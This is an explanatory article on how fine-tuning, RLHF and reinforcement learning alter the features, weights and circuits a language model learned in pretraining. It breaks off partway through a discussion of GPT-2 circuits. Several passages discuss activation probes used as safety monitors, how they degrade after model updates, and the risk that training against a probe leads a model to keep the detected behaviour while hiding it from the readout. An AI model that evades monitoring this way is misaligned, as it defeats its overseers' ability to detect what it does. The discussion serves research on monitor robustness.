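# How much fine-tuning and RLHF change the features a language model learned in pretraining

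## Features, readouts and post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Developers usually make a chat model, the kind that answers users, by applying several of these methods in turn to a base model.

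Pretraining gives a language model internal structure that researchers can measure. For example, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence can often classify the tone as positive or negative, or a request as harmful or harmless. Some developers build safety monitors from such formulas. Post-training then changes the weights that produce those numbers. How much the structure changes is partly an empirical question, but it also depends partly on what one counts as a change.

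### Activations and features

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, holds one vector of numbers per token and updates it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token. Each attention layer (which moves information between tokens) and each MLP layer (which works on one token at a time) reads a linear projection of the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector *h* that a model holds at one layer for one token, and in most work on this subject it comes from the residual stream.

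The axes of the residual stream have no special status, because every layer reads from and writes to the stream through linear maps. If you rotated the whole stream and every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave the same (layer normalisation complicates this slightly). Two models can therefore give identical answers even though a measurement built for one gives meaningless results on the other. A complete rotation is unlikely in fine-tuning, which starts from the base model's weights and changes them gradually, but training on outputs alone doesn't rule out a partial one.

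A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that activations encode, usually as a direction. In the picture that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, an activation is a weighted sum of such directions. Writing *v*ᵢ for the direction of feature *i* and *z*ᵢ for its value on a given input:

*h* = *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ

The familiar example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Whether a sentence is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but once the model has computed the answer, it stores that answer linearly, as an amount along some direction.

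This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds only in part. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. Whether a feature appears linear also depends heavily on how researchers define it. When they fitted linear classifiers to a model trained on records of the board game Othello, the classifiers were 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, and 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. On that view, a fine-tuned model is a new model, and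 evidence from its base version does not automatically apply to it.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the interference that overlap causes, in which a measurement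 along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input.

### Readouts

A readout is any function that takes activations and returns a score for a concept. The usual kind is linear:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *w* is a vector with one entry per dimension and *b* is a constant. To make a yes-or-no decision, one sets a threshold *T* and flags every input whose score is at least *T*. A probe is a readout fitted to labelled examples, such as activations from a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless prompts. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used the term for classifiers that measure how well a linear boundary separates the classes at each layer. They blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the model, so training the probe did not change the model. Targeted pressure is training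 that removes this barrier by making the model's loss or reward depend on the readout's score.

Putting the sum for *h* into the formula shows what a readout depends on:

score = *z*₁(*w*·*v*₁) + *z*₂(*w*·*v*₂) + … + *z*ₘ(*w*·*v*ₘ) + *b*

For a readout *w* to measure concept *c*, *w*·*v*_c has to be large, and *w*·*v*ⱼ has to be close to zero for the other features likely to be active at the same time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that *w* therefore need not point along *v*_c. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but two linear probes recover both features perfectly because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. So a readout can become inaccurate when a neighbouring feature's direction changes, even if its own feature's direction does not.

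Garg and colleagues also show that a layer needs less width to store features linearly than to make them linearly readable. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, the layer needs a width of order *k* log(*m*/*k*) when any decoding method is allowed. If the decoder must be linear, the leading factor of *k* becomes roughly *k*².

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) stressed in *Probing Classifiers*. He cites an experiment in which the probed property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still detect it in the trained model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

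Most studies grade readouts by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for machine-learning students, describes AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it, and neither does changing *T*.

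The false-alarm rate can rise sharply while the AUC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold *T* is set so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the AUC is unchanged but about 15% of harmless prompts now exceed *T*. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a similar increase in practice. They held probes and thresholds fixed across public model updates, and in the worst of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

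Unlike a probe, which needs someone to name the concept first, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only unlabelled activations, as Cunningham and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An SAE is a small two-layer network. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of values called latents, *f* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc), where σ is a function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then approximately reconstructs the activation as *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the latents, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The columns of *W*_dec form a large dictionary of directions, and the SAE represents each activation as a weighted sum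 of a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. However, a latent is only a candidate feature. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE may split one feature of the network across several latents, and that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

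### How post-training works

Supervised fine-tuning keeps pretraining's objective, next-token prediction, but changes the data. Developers collect prompts with answers they approve of and train the model to make those answers more probable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. Minimising its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a fixed reference copy of the model.

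In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model. For example, the program gives a reward when the language model's final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or when its code passes a set of tests.

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sometimes does. The penalty is the average, over the model's own answers *y* to a prompt *x*, of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*), where π gives the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref those of a reference model, commonly the version from before this stage. Developers multiply the penalty by a coefficient and subtract it from the reward, so the reward falls as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. The penalty constrains only output probabilities, so the rotated model described above would have a penalty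 of zero even though every activation in it had changed.

Developers can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to carry out any of these methods while training far fewer parameters. They freeze an original weight matrix *W*, train two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and run the model with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. The rank limits how many directions the update to that matrix can write to, but not which directions they are or how large the update is along each one.

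### Five meanings of "the representation changed"

A frozen readout applies the *w* and *b* fitted on one version of a model, and often the same threshold, to a later version. A refitted readout is fitted again on the later version's activations, which requires labelled examples. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as one in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) that trains the probe for a few steps from its current weights after each update to the model.

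How each kind fares depends on what has happened to the feature in question.

| What happened | Frozen readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's direction rotated | Loses signal as *w*·*v*_c shrinks | Works again with a new *w* |
| The feature fires more or less often, or more or less strongly | May still rank inputs well, but the threshold is off | Works, unless the feature now hardly fires |
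| Later layers use the feature differently | Still detects the concept; no longer predicts behaviour | The same |
| A new feature appeared | Breaks if *w* overlaps the new direction, or if the new feature now carries the concept | Works if the labelled examples cover the new feature |
| The information is gone | Fails | Fails |

If *w* originally pointed along the feature, rotating the feature by 30 degrees reduces the frozen readout's signal by about 13%, and rotating it by 90 degrees removes the signal entirely.

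Whether a change in a readout's firing is an error depends on what the readout is meant to track. French text is still French after fine-tuning, so a lower score for French is an error. But if the readout tracks whether the model is about to refuse, post-training may have changed how often the model refuses, and a readout that fires less often may still be accurate.

A change in later layers does not affect *h* at the readout layer, so no score computed there can detect it. A monitor might still detect a harmful request correctly when later layers no longer turn that information into a refusal. This is a failure if the goal is to predict behaviour, and refitting the monitor on the same labels will not reveal it.

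Loss of information is harder to establish than it appears from the table, because a linear refit can fail while the information is still there in another form. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two sparse features share one dimension. No linear decoder explains more than half of the variance of each, but a decoder that also sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of it once the features are sparse enough.

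If a frozen readout fails but a refitted one succeeds on the same model, the information has survived and its encoding has changed in some way. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports this pattern for many probes that degraded after fine-tuning. However, a successful refit shows only that some direction separates the labelled examples. The model may not use that direction, and the direction may represent something that is only correlated with the concept.

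Most of the evidence on how post-training affects readouts comes from training that did not target them. Developers wanted better answers, and any change in a readout's score, *w*·*h*, was a side effect. When the score is part of the training objective, the model can lower it either by no longer doing what the readout detects or by continuing to do it with activations that score lower. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* names the second outcome as a risk with frozen probes. It is unclear how far the evidence from untargeted training applies to training that targets a readout.

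## How far fine-tuning moves the weights

The simplest way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. Many developers publish both sets of weights, and researchers can subtract them without running either model. For a weight matrix *W*, the result is a matrix of differences, Δ*W*. Researchers have measured its size and rank, the share of its entries that are zero, and the directions in which it acts.

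### A few hundred free parameters

Some of the early evidence came from an experiment that restricted how the weights could move. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + *P*(*s*)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, *s* is a list of *d* numbers that start at zero, and *P* is a fixed random map that spreads those *d* numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only *s*. They repeated this for values of *d* from 10 to 10,000 and took the smallest one that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning as their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. In the version that worked best, they also trained one scaling factor per layer, and these count towards *d*.

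They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models pretrained to fill in masked words, on two paraphrase tasks. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP about 363,000.

| Model | Free parameters needed, MRPC | Free parameters needed, QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These models have hundreds of millions of weights, and the larger ones tended to need fewer free parameters to learn a new task in fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and tested it every 10,000 updates on six tasks. The number of free parameters needed for those tasks kept falling, although pretraining never used them. They interpret pretraining as learning a compression scheme, in which a better model needs a shorter description of each new task.

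The 90% criterion is fairly lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 85% on a balanced two-way task, where guessing scores 50%, the target is 76.5%, which is about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's gain over guessing. The random map also spreads even a few hundred numbers over all the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that the weights moved only a little. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't confined to the random subspace, so it may reach a quite different solution.

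### The kernel view

If fine-tuning stays close enough to the pretrained weights, the model's output should be roughly a linear function of the weight change. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested when this holds. They require two conditions. One is linearization, which means that a first-order approximation predicts the change in the output *f* on an input *x*:

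*f*(*x*; θ + Δθ) − *f*(*x*; θ) ≈ ∇*f*(*x*; θ) · Δθ

The other condition is fixed features, meaning the gradient ∇*f*(*x*; θ) is about the same before and after training. When both conditions hold, the pretrained model alone determines how training on one example affects the output on another. For plain gradient descent, a step on *x*′ changes the output on *x* in proportion to the neural tangent kernel, *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀).

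The "features" here are gradients rather than activations, but the gradient for a weight matrix combines the activations entering that matrix with a signal passed back from later layers. If no gradient changed, the activations could have changed little except in scale, so a frozen readout should mostly keep working.

Malladi and colleagues prove that both conditions hold in the limit of a very wide network, provided the pretrained model can already solve the task when it is posed as a fill-in-the-blank question. For example, to classify a film review, one can append "It was ___" and compare the probabilities the model gives to "great" and "terrible". If the model's answers are nearly right at the start of fine-tuning, the error signal is small, so the weights change little.

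They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A classifier built from the kernel consistently performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and the two conditions also held on 8 of those. Most of the failures were on tasks with awkward prompts. In one task, which was to sort questions by type, the prompt was just a colon. With 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier scored 56.0% on that task, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

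Malladi and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The test for linearization required the linear approximation to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The test for fixed features required the average relative distance between the kernels before and after training to stay below 2, which seems loose. The kernel also contains only inner products between gradients, so it would not change if all the gradients rotated together. The experiments cover one masked language model and small classification datasets, which is very different from training a chat model on many long answers.

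### New singular directions under LoRA

More recent work looks at the directions in which each matrix acts. The singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as a sum:

*W* = σ₁*p*₁*q*₁ᵀ + σ₂*p*₂*q*₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along *q*ᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along *p*ᵢ. Terms with larger singular values usually matter more. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) took the ten output directions with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix and found the most similar direction to each in the pretrained matrix. They called a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to that closest match was below a chosen threshold.

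Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to existing directions in the weights and produced almost no intruder dimensions (new, high-ranking singular directions), even at cosine-similarity thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA added intruder dimensions in RoBERTa-base and in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or mathematics. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. Shuttleworth and colleagues tracked one matrix through training and found that the intruders' singular values grew gradually, moving them up the ranking.

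An intruder may be a new combination of directions that the pretrained matrix could already write to, since an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, the intruder could still shift the score of any readout whose *w* overlaps it.

The behavioural results are mixed on whether LoRA disrupts pretrained structure more than full fine-tuning does. LoRA models usually forgot less of what they had learned in pretraining, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. But they forgot more at high learning rates, which also produced more intruder dimensions, and after training on six tasks in sequence.

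### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. By this measure, 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning (in which the paper includes DPO and similar methods), compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86.0% of weights were unchanged.

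The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices, except for the layer-normalisation parameters, which barely changed. The updates had nearly full rank, at over 99% of the maximum on average in the four models checked. Sparsity and low rank are therefore different properties. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but can act on every input direction, whereas a rank-1 LoRA update can alter every entry but responds to only one input direction.

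Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. The resulting model did as well as or better than the fully trained model on the tasks they tested, and more than 90% of its weights matched the fully trained model's. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) describes a similar test for on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates answers and learns from a teacher's judgments of them. Training only the weights that had changed in a full run gave a peak accuracy of 35.10%, against 35.52% for full training and 32.92% for an equally large random set of weights. So the choice of weights matters, but even the random set came within three percentage points of full training.

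Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the share of weights left unchanged mainly to the training data. When the examples are close to what the model would already write, its weights need to change little. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only 6.8% unchanged. Removing both the KL penalty and gradient clipping made almost no difference, lowering the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%.

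#### How much is rounding?

Most of these models store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, so a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is a poor test of whether a weight has changed. A weight near 0.0005 can move by two whole steps and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a tolerance that scales with each weight. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. In two models trained from Qwen3-14B to similar mathematics scores, reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 18.8%.

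Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, while the model computes with a bf16 copy. Papers from 2026 on making distributed training more efficient show that rounding keeps most single-step updates from changing the bf16 copy. In a typical case from *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the learning rate is 3×10⁻⁶ and one step moves a weight by about that amount, but a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 4×10⁻⁵ before its bf16 value changes. That takes around 13 steps in the same direction. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), almost none of the bf16 weights changed from one synchronisation to the next, but many more changed in 32-bit precision. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B only 1.27% of the weights that moved in 32-bit precision also moved in bf16 after one step.

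Those figures describe single steps or synchronisations, but small changes in the master copy accumulate over a full run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate, and cite a concurrent result by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits.

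Rounding therefore accounts for most of the exact zeros, but it can't explain all of them, because developers also store supervised models in bf16 and those models show far fewer unchanged weights. Reinforcement learning probably makes smaller total changes, because it uses low learning rates and familiar data, and bf16 then rounds many of those changes away. The lost changes don't affect the deployed model, which computes its activations from the rounded weights.

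#### Where the updates go

Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model also influences which parts of the weights change. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the output probabilities only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty. If a step changes them by a KL divergence of at most *D*, the weights move by at most about √(2*D*/μ), where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to weight changes along any direction the update uses. A small enough step cannot rotate a weight matrix's leading singular directions very far.

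The bound holds only if μ is above zero. Some weight changes, such as a rotation of the whole residual stream, leave every output the same. The sensitivity along such a change is zero, so the bound doesn't limit its size. The bound also applies to each training step separately, and a run may have thousands of steps.

The measurements fit the argument. In models built on Qwen3-8B-Base, reinforcement learning left the singular values nearly identical and rotated the leading directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. Zhu and colleagues found the same stability after DPO and in models trained to use tools. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full supervised fine-tuning preserves singular directions well, but they were comparing it with LoRA, so the findings are compatible.

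To test whether pretrained structure causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues rotated or permuted parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computed, then repeated the training. In those two layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run no more than chance would predict. The overlap stayed high in the other layers. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, and small updates are more likely to change small entries in bf16, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of pretrained structure from that of bf16 precision.

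Even when separate runs change the same weights, they may change them differently. Five runs from one 1.5-billion-parameter model overlapped by about 0.58 in a middle layer, compared with about 0.44 expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the updates of two reinforcement-learning models at the same layer were almost perpendicular. One run's update is probably a poor predictor of the direction of the next.

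### Why fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that fine-tuning can damage good features even when it fits the training data perfectly. Their model has two linear layers:

prediction = *a* · (*Fx*)

The matrix *F* maps a high-dimensional input *x* to a few features, and the output head *a* combines them into a prediction. The correct answer is *a*⋆ · (*F*⋆*x*). Pretraining produces a matrix *F*₀ within distance ε of *F*⋆, up to rotation. The head starts at random values or at zero. The training inputs cover only some directions in the input space, while the test inputs cover all of them.

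The proof has three steps:

1. The gradient for *F* is a product that includes the training inputs. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to all of them, the gradient has no effect on *Fu*. Features change for inputs like the training data and stay as they were in the perpendicular directions.
2. The head and the features move together. With very small steps, the matrix *aa*ᵀ − *FF*ᵀ stays constant throughout training, so the head cannot move far unless *F* does too.
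3. To be accurate in the untrained directions, where the features are still the pretrained ones, the head must come close to *a*⋆. It starts far away, so getting there means changing *F* a lot in the trained directions, which causes errors there. If the head doesn't get there, the errors are in the untrained directions.

Either way some inputs have a high error. Kumar and colleagues give a lower bound on the root-mean-square test error, which holds at every moment of training:

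error ≥ √σ_min · [ (cos θ / √*k*) · min(φ, φ²/‖*w*⋆‖) / (1 + ‖*w*⋆‖)² − ε ]

Here *k* is the number of features, σ_min measures how well the test inputs cover their least common direction, θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the untrained directions, and *w*⋆ is the true solution *F*⋆ᵀ*a*⋆. The quantity φ, defined by φ² = |(*a*₀·*a*⋆)² − (*a*⋆·*a*⋆)²|, measures how badly the initial head *a*₀ is aligned with *a*⋆. The bound is informative only when the pretrained features are good enough for ε to be smaller than the other term. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

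Suppose a model has two inputs and one feature. The correct answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, the pretrained feature is also *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the head multiplies the feature by *a*, which starts at 0. In the training data, *x*₂ is always 0. Training raises *a* and the feature's weight on *x*₁ together until their product is 1, which happens at *a* ≈ 0.79 and a weight of about 1.27. The feature's weight on *x*₂ stays at 1. The model therefore predicts *x*₁ + 0.79*x*₂, which fits the training data perfectly, but its coefficient on *x*₂ is 21% too low.

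Suppose instead that we train the head first, with the feature frozen. The head reaches *a* = 1, where the error is zero, so full fine-tuning then has no gradient and leaves the feature unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove this for perfect pretrained features. They have no proof for imperfect ones, but starting with a nearly correct head should still leave less error for changes in the features to correct.

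Experiments on image classifiers tested the idea. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on images like the training data and 59.3% on images from different sources. Training only the head gave 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head and then the whole network did best on both, at 85.7% and 68.9%. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 on familiar images and by 0.0167 on unfamiliar ones, a much smaller difference than the linear model would suggest. Training the head first reduced both movements by a factor of nearly 20, so the results support that part of the theory more strongly.

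Ordinary chat training keeps the pretrained output layer instead of starting with a random head. That layer already predicts tokens well, so φ should be small and there should be less distortion of this kind. Malladi and colleagues reach a similar condition by using prompts that let RoBERTa keep its pretrained word predictor. The theorem applies more naturally to reward models and classifiers, where developers often attach a new head to a language model. If distortion does occur, the features move for some inputs but not others, so no single correction to a frozen readout's threshold would work for both.

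### What weight measurements miss

A small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. DPO made GPT-2 produce much less toxic text while leaving its weights nearly identical. The effect depends on how the individual changes combine. Suppose every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix goes up or down by 10⁻⁴. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the update can stretch an input of length 1 into an output of length at most about 0.013. With the same average change per weight, the output can reach a length of 0.41, or 32 times as much, if the signs line up in a rank-1 pattern.

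Shuttleworth and colleagues found something similar by editing trained models. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, they scaled the top intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused, and accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%. Forgetting increased when they instead made edits of about the same size to pretrained directions, scaling down those with similar singular values.

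Large differences are just as hard to interpret. The base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B have unusually different weights, but that alone doesn't show which features changed. Part of an attention layer applies one matrix, *W*_V, and then another, *W*_O. Replacing them with *RW*_V and *W*_O*R*ᵀ, for any rotation *R*, leaves their product the same. This can change nearly every entry in both matrices, but apart from rounding, the residual stream stays the same on every input, and so does the score of any readout fitted to it. Zhu and colleagues used rotations of this kind in their experiment.

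## Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Weight differences are a poor guide to how a model's computation has changed, so researchers study the computation directly by looking at circuits. A circuit is the set of connected components that a model uses to carry out a particular task. These components are usually MLP layers and attention heads. An attention head is a unit within an attention layer that copies information from earlier tokens to a later one. After finding the circuit for a task in a base model, researchers can check whether a fine-tuned model still uses it.

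Several studies have found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or reroutes mechanisms the base model already had. One study found extensive changes on tasks the base model does badly.

### One circuit in four models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how models keep track of which object is in which box. Each prompt places seven objects in seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The correct next word here is "apple", and a random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

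"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it on a task that requires tracking which object is in which box. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations between users and a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning. None of this data was about boxes, but the arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%.

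To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they used a method called path patching. They paired each prompt with a noise prompt that had different boxes and objects. They then ran the model on the original prompt while replacing the signal along one path, from one component to another, with the signal from the noise prompt. If the probability of the correct answer went from *p*_org to *p*_patch, the path's score was (*p*_patch − *p*_org)/*p*_org, and the paths with the most negative scores mattered most. They started with the heads that directly affected the output and worked backwards. After dropping heads that contributed less than 1%, they had 72 of the model's 1,024 heads, in four groups:

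1. Five Structure Reader heads collect information where the queried box's label first appears in the list.
2. Twenty Position Detector heads work at the label in the final sentence and find the position of the correct object.
3. Seven Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token.
4. Forty Value Fetcher heads use the position to look back at the object and copy it to the output.

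The circuit mainly tracks where the correct object is in the list, rather than what it is. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying the outputs of the position heads from one prompt, whose correct object was third in the list, into another that asked about the first box. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list.

They tested the same 72 heads in all four models by fixing every other head's output at its average value.

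| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only Llama-7B's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0% to 1%. Llama-7B's circuit therefore still works in the fine-tuned models. In the two arithmetic models, it does better than the full Llama-7B but falls 9 or 10 percentage points short of those models' full accuracy. The test kept all the MLP layers in place, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed what they compute.

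When Prakash and colleagues searched for a circuit in Goat-7B directly, they found 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in Llama-7B's circuit. They conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. Some of the difference in size may come from the search, which began with 200 candidate heads in Goat-7B but only 90 in Llama-7B. Many of the extra heads also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning. With only Goat-7B's 175 heads active, Llama-7B scored 77%, 11 points better than with all its heads. They suspect that some of the heads they switched off had been pushing the model away from the correct answer.

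### Cross-model activation patching

To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching copies activations between two runs of one model on different prompts. The cross-model version copies them between two models on the same prompt:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
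2. Run the base model on that prompt, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the base model compute an answer as usual, and compare its accuracy with that of the unpatched base model.

Patching in the Value Fetcher heads from either arithmetic model raised Llama-7B to that model's full accuracy. Patching in the Position Transmitter heads also improved accuracy substantially. The Value Fetcher heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs reflect any improvement in the heads before them. The Value Fetcher result therefore doesn't show that those heads themselves improved. The Position Transmitter result suggests that at least part of the gain arose earlier in the circuit.

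The success of the patching is also evidence that the fine-tuned models encode this information similarly to Llama-7B. Llama-7B's later layers had never received activations from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B, yet they used them correctly, in effect acting as frozen readouts of a later version of the model. Prakash and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models could have moved this information to completely different directions, in which case the patches should have failed. They studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and say more of both are needed to establish whether this is typical.

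### Amplified heads in GPT-2

Training on the task itself produces a similar pattern, at least when the base model is already good at it. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", and the model should continue with "Rebecca".

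Earlier work had mapped the circuit in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice. S-Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "Mark", and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative Name Mover heads partly oppose them by lowering the score of the correct name. Backup Name Mover heads take over if the main Name Mover heads are disabled.

Performance is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. In the original model, the difference was about 3.5, which makes the correct name roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one. It rose to 11.56 after three epochs (passes through the training data) and 26.83 after 100.

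Chhabra and colleagues found three sources for the increase:

- Existing heads did the same job more strongly. One Name Mover paid less attention to the wrong name and wrote the correct one more strongly to the residual stream.
- New heads joined the circuit and copied mechanisms that were already there.
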